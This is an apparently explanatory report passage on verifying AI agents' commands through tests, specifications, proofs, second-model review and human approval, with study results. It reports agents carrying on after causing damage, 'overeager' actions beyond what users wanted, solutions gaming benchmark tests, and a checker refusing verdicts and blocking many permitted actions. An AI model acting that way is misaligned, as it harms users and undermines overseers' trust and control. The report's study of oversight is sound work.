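Undoing an error also requires someone to notice it. In the reports Zhong and colleagues collected, 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known involved the agent carrying on as if nothing had gone wrong. Users noticed the damage immediately in 83% of cases, but collections of user reports like this one leave out most damage that nobody discovered. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

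None of these methods helps much with a command that only reads data. The query that counted an order once for each parcel would make the same mistake in a sandbox. It changes no files, so a report of its effects would contain little except the wrong total, and there would be nothing to roll back.

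## Tests, specifications and proofs

The query that counted an order once for each parcel passes every check described so far. No check can find its error without a separate statement of what the total should be.

A specification is a statement, separate from the command, of what must be true after the command runs or what the command must return. It can be a sentence, a formula or a list of examples with their right answers. For the log deletion, it might be "every log older than 30 days is gone, and every other file is unchanged". The `+3` command is wrong only because it violates that specification, so any check that catches the error needs a specification of some kind. Someone who notices in a dry run that last week's logs would be deleted is using one, even if they never wrote it down.

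A test compares a command with its specification in chosen cases. A proof covers every case that the specification allows.

### Testing the log deletion

An example test runs the command on a case with a known answer. A tester could create a directory with six logs that last changed 2, 10, 29, 30, 31 and 90 days ago, run the command and check which logs remain.

Because `find` rounds ages down to whole days, `+30` should leave the 30-day log in place.

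| Age test in the command | Logs deleted (age in days) |
|---|---|
| `-mtime +30` | 31, 90 |
| `-mtime +3` | 10, 29, 30, 31, 90 |
| `-mtime +29` | 30, 31, 90 |
| `-mtime 30` | 30 |
| `-mtime -30` | 2, 10, 29 |

The `+3` command fails the test because it deletes three logs that should stay. It would have passed if the directory had held only the 2-day and 90-day logs. Commands with `+29`, `+30` and `+31` also delete different logs near the limit, so the tester has to ask the user whether the 30-day log should be deleted.

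This test still misses an error because all six files are logs. The command sets no condition on file names, so it would also delete a 90-day-old settings file in the same directory. Adding such a file to the test would reveal the error.

### Properties and generated inputs

A property test checks whether a general statement holds for many generated inputs. For the log deletion command, a program could generate hundreds of directories with random ages, names and subfolders. After each run, a short script would check that no file aged 30 days or less had disappeared.

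Random inputs can miss boundaries. If ages are spread evenly over 90 days, each log has a 1 in 90 chance of being between 30 and 31 days old, the only range in which `+29` and `+30` differ. A run with 100 logs would include such a log about 67% of the time, and a run with 500 logs 99.6% of the time. Testers therefore usually add boundary values by hand.

The generator must also produce inputs that meet the command's requirements. If a program requires a sorted list, random lists are nearly useless, because only one of the roughly 3.6 million orderings of ten different numbers is sorted. The generator in *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds lists that already meet such conditions.

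Properties are especially useful when nobody knows the right answer. One such property is that the value of the shipped orders can't exceed the value of all orders. In the parcel example, all four orders together are worth $490, so the $910 total fails this test. The same kind of error would pass the test if the unshipped orders were worth more than the amount counted twice.

### Comparing independently written versions

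Comparing the results of two separately written versions of a command can also reveal an error. The faulty parcel query returns $910 and the version without a join returns $410, so at least one is wrong, although the comparison doesn't show which.

Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, used this method on 20,375 programs that had passed the official tests of AtCoder, a programming contest site. Coding agents wrote difficult inputs for each problem. The researchers ran eight accepted solutions on every input and counted the majority's output as correct. They resolved disputed answers with simple programs that try every possibility. Using the inputs from one agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, they confirmed that 589 of the accepted programs (2.9%) were faulty.

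The method also raised false alarms. In 125 cases, a wider vote among 80 accepted programs supported the flagged program's output over that of the eight. Of these, 123 came from a single problem, where most of the eight apparently shared the same mistake. Across all five agents in the study, another 1,094 programs failed only on inputs that the problem's rules excluded, more than the 906 with confirmed faults.

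### How much wrong code passes its tests

HumanEval's 164 programming tasks originally had only a few tests each, and in 2023 the EvalPlus project added many more. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write 1,640 HumanEval programs in the language Dafny and converted them to Python. Of these, 92.6% passed the original tests and 77.4% passed the extended ones, so about one in six of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extended ones.

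Tests for real software have similar gaps. SWE-bench measures how well agents repair published programs, using the developers' own tests to check the repairs. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests and fixed errors in how SWE-bench read its test results. They found 345 wrong repairs that the benchmark had recorded as correct.

One of those tasks required a curve-fitting function to handle missing data in two columns, x and y. The original test removed data from both columns. An agent's repair dropped the missing entries from each column separately and stopped with an error if the columns then differed in length, as they do when only x has gaps. The repair probably had a worse fault too. If x and y each lacked one value in different rows, the lengths would match and the function would fit a curve to mismatched pairs without an error.

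A newer audit suggests that the problem persists in better models. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 solutions that had passed the tests of five benchmarks. The solutions came from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An auditing agent compared each solution with its task and wrote new tests for requirements that the code seemed to violate. A new test counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the task required the behaviour. Of the solutions, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one such test.

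One of the failed solutions was supposed to let users of a programming language assign values to a list in reverse order. Suppose the list `a` is 10, 20, 30, and a user assigns `a` to its own reverse. The result should be 30, 20, 10. The agent's code copied one value at a time within the same list, so it would overwrite the 30 before reading it and produce 10, 20, 10. The official tests only assigned values from a different list.

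The failure rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose tests were written by hand to avoid this weakness. DeepSWE supplied 2,848 of the 4,487 solutions, so it largely determines the average. Some failures also came from gaming the tests rather than from honest mistakes, and models judged what each task required, so the 34.4% average is only a rough guide to the rate of unintended errors.

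Writing more tests in advance may help less than examining the finished code. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthens a benchmark's tests before any agent attempts the tasks. It adds tests that cover previously untested code and reject plausible but wrong repairs. When Yao and colleagues applied this method to three of their benchmarks, it caught only 9.9% of the solutions that their audit had rejected. Tests also tend to check little beyond the requested change. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) attributes 36.4% of the repairs it judged certainly incorrect to faulty changes beyond those needed.

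### When one model writes both the code and the tests

If a model misreads "30 days" as "3 days", it may write `+3` in the command and then write a test that checks that a ten-day-old log has been deleted. The test passes because it is based on the same misreading as the command.

Models can write test inputs that expose errors nearly as well as official tests do. On AtCoder programs that the official tests had rejected, the five agents' inputs exposed 91.9% to 93.2% of the logic errors. The official tests exposed 93.6% when rerun, and the same number of random inputs exposed about 83%. But the agents supplied only the inputs. Human solutions determined the correct outputs, because a model may write a test with the wrong expected output. Yao and colleagues used reference solutions for the same reason.

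Ordinary work rarely comes with a reference solution, so it is sensible for the model to propose test cases and for a person to confirm the expected results. For the log deletion, the person would say whether each of six files should be kept or deleted.

### What a proof checker establishes

A formal specification usually has two parts. The precondition, P, describes which inputs are allowed, and the postcondition, Q, describes how the output must relate to the input. A program M is correct if:

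for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(x, M(x)) holds

To check that no allowed input makes a program violate its postcondition, Dafny (a programming language) and Verus (a tool for Rust programs) generate logical formulas and pass them to an automatic solver. They accept the program only if the solver can prove the formulas. In Lean, the author writes an explicit proof, and a small program called the kernel checks each step.

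Loops are the hard part, because a loop can run any number of times. The author has to supply an invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, give the example of a program that reverses the digits of a number. For 123, it goes through these steps:

| Digits left | Result so far |
|---|---|
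| 123 | 0 |
| 12 | 3 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 0 | 321 |

The invariant is that moving the remaining digits onto the result so far gives the right answer. The proof shows that this is true at the start and stays true after each pass, so when no digits remain, the result is the right answer. The proof does not depend on any particular number, so it covers all 4.3 billion inputs the program accepts, including those whose reversal is too large to store.

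When a model makes a mistake in a proof, the checker rejects the proof and the model can try again, so proof writing is well suited to models that make frequent errors.

### Models can now write many of the proofs

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models usually had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages.

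| Language | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The rates in the middle column overstate what any one model could do. The tasks also differed somewhat between languages, so the table doesn't rank the languages precisely.

In May 2026, proofs still looked like the main obstacle. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,006 contest problems in Rust. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of them at the first attempt, but given the correct code and specification, it produced a valid Verus proof for only 13.8%. On a set of 200 problems, it reached 48.5% after ten rounds of corrections.

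By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had proved in Lean all 1,325 theorems that Serbanuta and colleagues derived from an earlier version of the benchmark. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. In a separate run with Verus, it solved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, although only 18 of those proofs passed at the first attempt. On a sample of ten theorems, the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 proved all of them at medium effort, while Haiku 4.5 proved none at any setting.

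Serbanuta and colleagues work for a company that verifies software. The benchmark's programs are short, with a median of 33 lines, and none use decimal arithmetic or complex data structures. But for small programs with a finished specification, writing the proof is no longer the main difficulty.

### Proved and still wrong

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Silva and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its postcondition required only that the result be zero or more, so Dafny also accepted a version that always returns 0. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the right answer is 462.

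A specification for the log deletion can contain a similar mistake. Suppose it requires only that no file in the log directory be older than 30 days. The command with the misplaced `-delete` satisfies this because it deletes every file there. The specification must also require that every other file be kept.

Experts also write incomplete specifications. IronFleet, a distributed system whose developers proved it correct in Dafny, was built to carry out each request exactly once, but its specification didn't require this. Silva and colleagues describe how other researchers removed the code that filters out repeated requests, and the system still passed verification. With that change, a payment system could charge a customer twice.

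A proof doesn't guarantee anything the specification omits, such as speed. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that verified 52 of 100 medium-difficulty contest programs. Only six of the 52 passed the contest's tests, while 44 ran out of time and two ran out of memory.

### How often generated specifications miss the intent

Models leave many gaps when they write a specification from an ordinary description. In a test by Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable specification for 57.2% of problems and Claude Opus 4.7 for 27.2%. Silva and colleagues examined a benchmark whose builders had asked a model to write a strong and a weak version of each specification. Among files with a single function, 70.2% of the specifications meant to be strong allowed more than one result for the same input.

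Vempaty and colleagues had Opus 4.7 write the specification, program and proof for contest problems in Rust. Of the 1,545 programs with complete proofs, 229 (14.8%) failed hidden tests, though errors in the tests or in the conversion to Rust could explain some of these failures. The specifications were often faulty even when the code worked. Of the 1,316 programs that passed the tests, only 40.7% also passed a further check of the specification.

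In the HumanEval experiment, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition. For the rest, Dafny had proved little more than that the program would finish without certain kinds of error. The model was following an example in its prompt that also had no postcondition, so the result mainly shows that Dafny can verify a program without checking that its output is correct.

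Other results are more encouraging. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) reports that models preserved the intended behaviour in 92% of the conditions they wrote for C functions, although only 31.4% of the functions passed verification. In the Lean project, agents restated 239 existing formal specifications in another notation, and neither tests nor reviews found a wrong one.

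The difference probably comes from what the models were given. The Lean agents began with a precise specification, and some of the VeriFast inputs were already formal, but the model working from contest descriptions had to work out every condition itself. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how well their results will carry over to customers' code, where someone has to write the specification from scratch.

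### Testing a specification

One way to test a postcondition is to give it wrong answers and see whether it accepts them. While building their benchmark, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues turned postconditions into small programs and ran them on deliberately incorrect outputs, which exposed 60 incomplete postconditions. One problem was to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 for both if the number is absent. Its postcondition accepted −9 and −8, which can't be positions in a list.

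Silva and colleagues test whether a specification determines the result. They call a specification strong if its postcondition permits exactly one output for every allowed input, and weak if it permits more than one for some input.

To show that a specification is strong, their tool writes a program that calls the original function twice with the same input, then uses Dafny to prove that the two results are equal. Dafny analyses a call using only the function's specification, not its code, so the proof can succeed only if the specification allows just one result for each input.

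To show that a specification is weak, the tool makes small changes to the program, keeps the altered versions that still pass verification, and runs them on generated inputs until one gives a different result from the original. This is how it found the ladder program that always returns 0. It identified 91.9% of the weak specifications in a set of 3,910 functions.

A weak specification isn't always a mistake, since some tasks have several right answers. A strong one can still be wrong. "Exactly the files older than 3 days are gone" allows only one outcome for any directory, but not the one the user wanted. One can catch this error by applying the specification to a few concrete cases, such as the six logs, and asking the user whether the results are right.

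### Which commands suit proof

Proof is most useful for long-lasting rules whose purpose is much simpler than their details. An access policy may have hundreds of lines that allow or deny particular actions, but its purpose may be as simple as "nobody outside the payroll team can read salary records".

Network rules can also have simple requirements. The router rule with the wrong mask was supposed to cover every address that begins with `10.0.4`. A solver could, without trying all 4.3 billion possible addresses, find that the rule doesn't cover `10.0.4.1`. Financial code often has simple requirements too, for example that a transfer never changes the total held in all accounts. Serbanuta and colleagues have used their verifier on code for Solana, a blockchain, since June 2026.

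Even then, the proof has to include the relevant facts about the running system. A valid proof could show that the network policy for `app: payment` blocks the right traffic, but the policy would protect nothing if the programs were labeled `app: payments`.

A one-off shell command is a poor candidate for formal proof. Creating six files to test the log deletion is much easier than proving it correct, which would require formal descriptions of `find`, the file system and the clock. If a model translated the command into such a description, the translation could change the command's meaning, a risk that *AutoSpec* (2026) raises for program code.

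Business queries are difficult to prove correct. A full specification of "the total value of shipped orders" would be almost as long as the query and could contain the same mistake, so testing simple properties and comparing the query with a second version are usually more practical. For a request like "remove the old branch", the user has to say which branch they mean before anyone can write a test or a proof.

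## Second models and human reviewers

When nobody has written a specification, another model or a person can review the command before it runs. A reviewer who reads the request might notice that `+3` in the command doesn't match the 30 days in the request. Review helps to the extent that it catches errors the writer and the earlier checks missed.

### The arithmetic of a second check

If 1% of an agent's commands are wrong, 10,000 commands contain 100 errors. A check that misses 10% of them leaves ten. If a second check also misses 10%, independently of the first, one error remains. But errors that get past one check are often hard for the next one to catch. If the second check misses half of the ten, five errors remain.

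Errors are correlated when two checks tend to miss the same cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of errors that both miss:

both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 when they are unrelated. With both miss rates at 10%, the share of errors missed by both is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. In the case where five errors remain, the correlation is about 0.44.

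People often suggest using a reviewer from a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models that judged whether statements were true, using simple classifiers to read each verdict from the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example, that drop would reduce the remaining errors from 4.2 to 3.3. Halving both miss rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce the remaining errors to 2.0.

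The measured benefit of pairing models from different families was also small. Both models accepted 9.8% of the false statements in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. A reviewer's accuracy therefore seems to matter more than its family.

### How often models make the same mistakes

In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-launch program, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment, testing 48 programs written by coding agents on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures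 came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Combining programs still prevented many failures. When Ron and colleagues took the majority output of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs, and 68% of the possible groups of three never failed.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gain, using programs written by 12 models for 224 contest-style problems. A vote among five programs raised the average success rate from 88% to 91%. Groups of five achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and groups from a single model achieved less than 30%.

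Voting on outputs suits calculations and queries, because running a query five times does no harm. Voting on the results of five deletions would require running each one on a separate copy of the system.

Voting can also do worse than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often on wrong answers, as do models from the same developer.

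Some of this agreement may come from the multiple-choice format. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) compared 24 models and found that, apart from overall skill, the largest shared pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. That pattern depended heavily on one small model. Commands have no answer letters, so the programming experiments are better evidence about them.

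### Asking the same model again

In self-review, a model rereads its own command and looks for errors. This can catch a slip such as a dropped zero, because the model can compare the command with the request again. But the review relies on the same knowledge used to write the command. A model that hasn't learned that `find` rounds ages down to whole days will write `+30` for "older than 30 days" and then approve it.

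Another method is to sample several answers from the model and take the most common one. This makes occasional mistakes less common, but it reinforces a mistake that the model usually makes. Suppose a model chooses between two commands and picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority of five samples will be right 68% of the time. If the model picks the right one only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 32% of the time.

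Agreement among samples measures only how strongly a model favours an answer, so it can't expose a mistake that comes from a misconception. The model may favour that wrong answer as strongly as it favours right answers to other questions.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to difficult exam questions, with 50 answers per question in each run. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Its most common answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so high agreement was hardly any evidence that an answer was right.

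The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, when told to reason step by step, was wrong in 28% of its high-agreement cases. Both models are old and the questions were chosen to be hard, so these rates don't apply to commands. They do show that one model can be more consistent than another and still be less accurate.

Asking opposite questions reveals some errors that repetition misses. A harness could ask a reviewer whether a command keeps every log from the last 30 days, then separately whether it deletes any of them. A reviewer that answers yes to both must be wrong. After correcting for models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the false statements that two models had both accepted in writing. A model that consistently misread `+3` as 30 days would still pass, because it would answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

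### When a model's uncertainty predicts its errors

A model can also abstain by declining to answer or passing the decision to a person. This prevents many errors only if the model is less confident when it is wrong.

Ding compared three measures of confidence for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions. Agreement among samples had a rank correlation with correctness of 0.31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.21 for the confidence the model stated and 0.19 for the probability it gave that its answer was true. With so few questions, these differences could be due to chance.

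Agreement was more informative on competition mathematics, where the correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.59 across models and prompts. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model's guesses rarely match. For the same reason, repeated sampling should reveal an invented server name more reliably than a wrong choice between staging and production.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested abstention on a task closer to writing commands. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled 120 tools by what they could do, such as deleting files or spending money, so that a harness could apply a user's rules. When a rule banned one type of action, the harness let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped. Sending low-confidence cases to a person reduced this to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. The model was confident in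 most of its mistakes, and only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

Detectors trained to recognise errors may also not transfer to new subjects. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false statements among those that two models had accepted. Given one false and one true statement from familiar data, it ranked the false one as riskier 82% of the time. On new datasets, the rate fell to around 65%. Guessing would give 50%.

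Uncertainty is probably most useful when the model can detect that information is missing, but the agents Ji and colleagues tested often guessed even then.

### Models that review code and commands

A model reviewing code does well when the error is visible in the code. In small tests for *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs planted in Python functions, such as an off-by-one error, in every run. Other bugs were errors only by the conventions of a particular field. For example, one function called for aircraft maintenance only when both the flight hours and the number of flights passed their limits, although either should be enough. Four models detected between 0% and 100% of such bugs, depending on the model and the field.

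A reviewer of commands has to know what the user allowed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks actions in place of the user. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or the output of tools, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A fast first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower pass reasons about the flagged ones.

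Anthropic's classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. It also let through 17%, or about nine, of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Employees had refused these actions or someone had flagged them afterwards, so the sample leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

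In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, it could treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested newer versions of this kind of checker on operations tasks with vague requests. The checkers judged actions that their own agents had proposed.

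| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Stronger models from the same companies were no better in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, Opus 5.5 let only one bad action through, but this was because it refused to give verdicts, and the product treats a refusal as a block. In another set of tasks, it also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions, while the default model blocked 23.

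These miss rates reflect gaps in the requests more than the checkers' judgement. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier output. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, but the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own. A careful person who hadn't been told this could have approved a broader deletion.

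Yang and colleagues then added a statement to each request specifying whose objects the agent could change, in which environment and in which part of the software. With this statement, the checkers missed between 8% and 26% of those 132 actions, down from between 67% and 92%, and blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the statement, none of the 384 runs included an out-of-scope action. The statements came from the answer key, so they were always complete. Statements written by users would be less reliable.

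Some errors remained even with clear rules. Codex's checker approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible.

### What approval rates show about people

Anthropic's post on auto mode also reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. The post gives no sample size or time period. Anthropic later reported a figure of 97%.

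A reviewer's approval rate depends on how many of the commands were bad, so it doesn't measure how often the reviewer is wrong. If 1% of prompts are for bad commands, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. A reviewer who approved 93% of prompts at random would catch only 7% of the bad commands. To measure human error, researchers need prompts whose right answer they already know.

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in a prepared environment without knowing which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. Testers rejected about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

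The testers were not working on their own projects and risked nothing by making mistakes, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the product that contains the classifier. But the decline over a session fits the accounts in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), in which practitioners say they gave up on reviewing because of fatigue, time pressure and too much information.

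The testers and the classifier also tended to miss the same commands. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers rejected six of those. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have rejected about 16. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

### Reviewers miss errors that give no signal

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code that failed a visible check, or code that passed the available checks but had a silent defect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects and stayed confident, sometimes after running general checks that could not have revealed the problem.

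A clearer record of the agent's work may not fix this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed and tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster than with the original display (by 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). They were also more confident that the agent was right when they missed an error (0.85). These effect sizes are imprecise because the test had only 12 participants.

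Ordinary permission prompts give reviewers even less information. Zhong and colleagues attributed 105 of 290 reports of file damage partly to failures of user review. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do.

### What might help reviewers

**Showing the effects of an action** has the best support. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 960 approval decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. In one case, a user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asked to send `report.csv`, an ordinary-looking file that it had filled with the full invoices several steps earlier.

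| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact action, user's restrictions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect summarised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The summary's own contribution is uncertain. After adjustment, it lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The unsafe requests came from attacks, but a reviewer would have the same difficulty if the agent had copied the invoices by mistake. Caper, the system by Wu and colleagues, gives a model reviewer similar evidence in its effects report.

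**Asking for approval less often** did not help by itself in Yan's main experiment. There, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that attempted 18 actions, seven of them beyond its assigned task. People who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. When a model handled the routine actions and people received only ten prompts, they blocked 53.9%.

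A third group set rules in advance and saw 10.9 prompts on average, but blocked only about 40%. Most of their rules required the assistant to ask first, and when it asked about unrequested actions, the group approved two-thirds of them. Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, since a person might want travel insurance they hadn't requested.

Reviewers may pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans also involve more matters of taste, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that people catch more errors in them.

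**Stating the expected result first** would give reviewers something to compare with the command's effect. A person who expects the log deletion to remove three files would question a list of 30. None of these experiments tested this practice, but it addresses the problem Dissanayake and colleagues observed, where people ran checks that couldn't reveal the defect.

**Requiring two people to approve** helps little if both approve commands without reading them carefully. Two reviewers who each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands would together catch 25% if their misses were independent, and fewer if they tended to miss the same commands. The method makes more sense for rare decisions that both people will study.

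### Human approval at an agent's speed

There is a strong case against having people routinely approve commands. With Hossain and colleagues' summary, reviewers took a median of 33 seconds per command. At that rate, reviewing 200 commands, which an agent can issue in one turn, would take 110 minutes. Reviewers who go faster miss most of the dangerous commands, and in Anthropic's test they added almost nothing to an automatic check.

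Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of the gap may come from differences in their work.

People can still contribute knowledge that the checker lacks. Nearly all the out-of-scope actions in Yang and colleagues' test broke rules that no model could have read, but that the files' owner might have known. The 13.6% also measures habitual clicking, which is a low standard for human judgement. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers rejected about three-quarters of the unsafe requests when they were given the full evidence. Anthropic itself recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

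It therefore seems best for people to state the permitted scope at the start and then be asked to approve only the few irreversible actions. In the sample of Claude tool calls described in the first section, 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, or 1 in 125. A person has time to study that many if the harness can recognise them.
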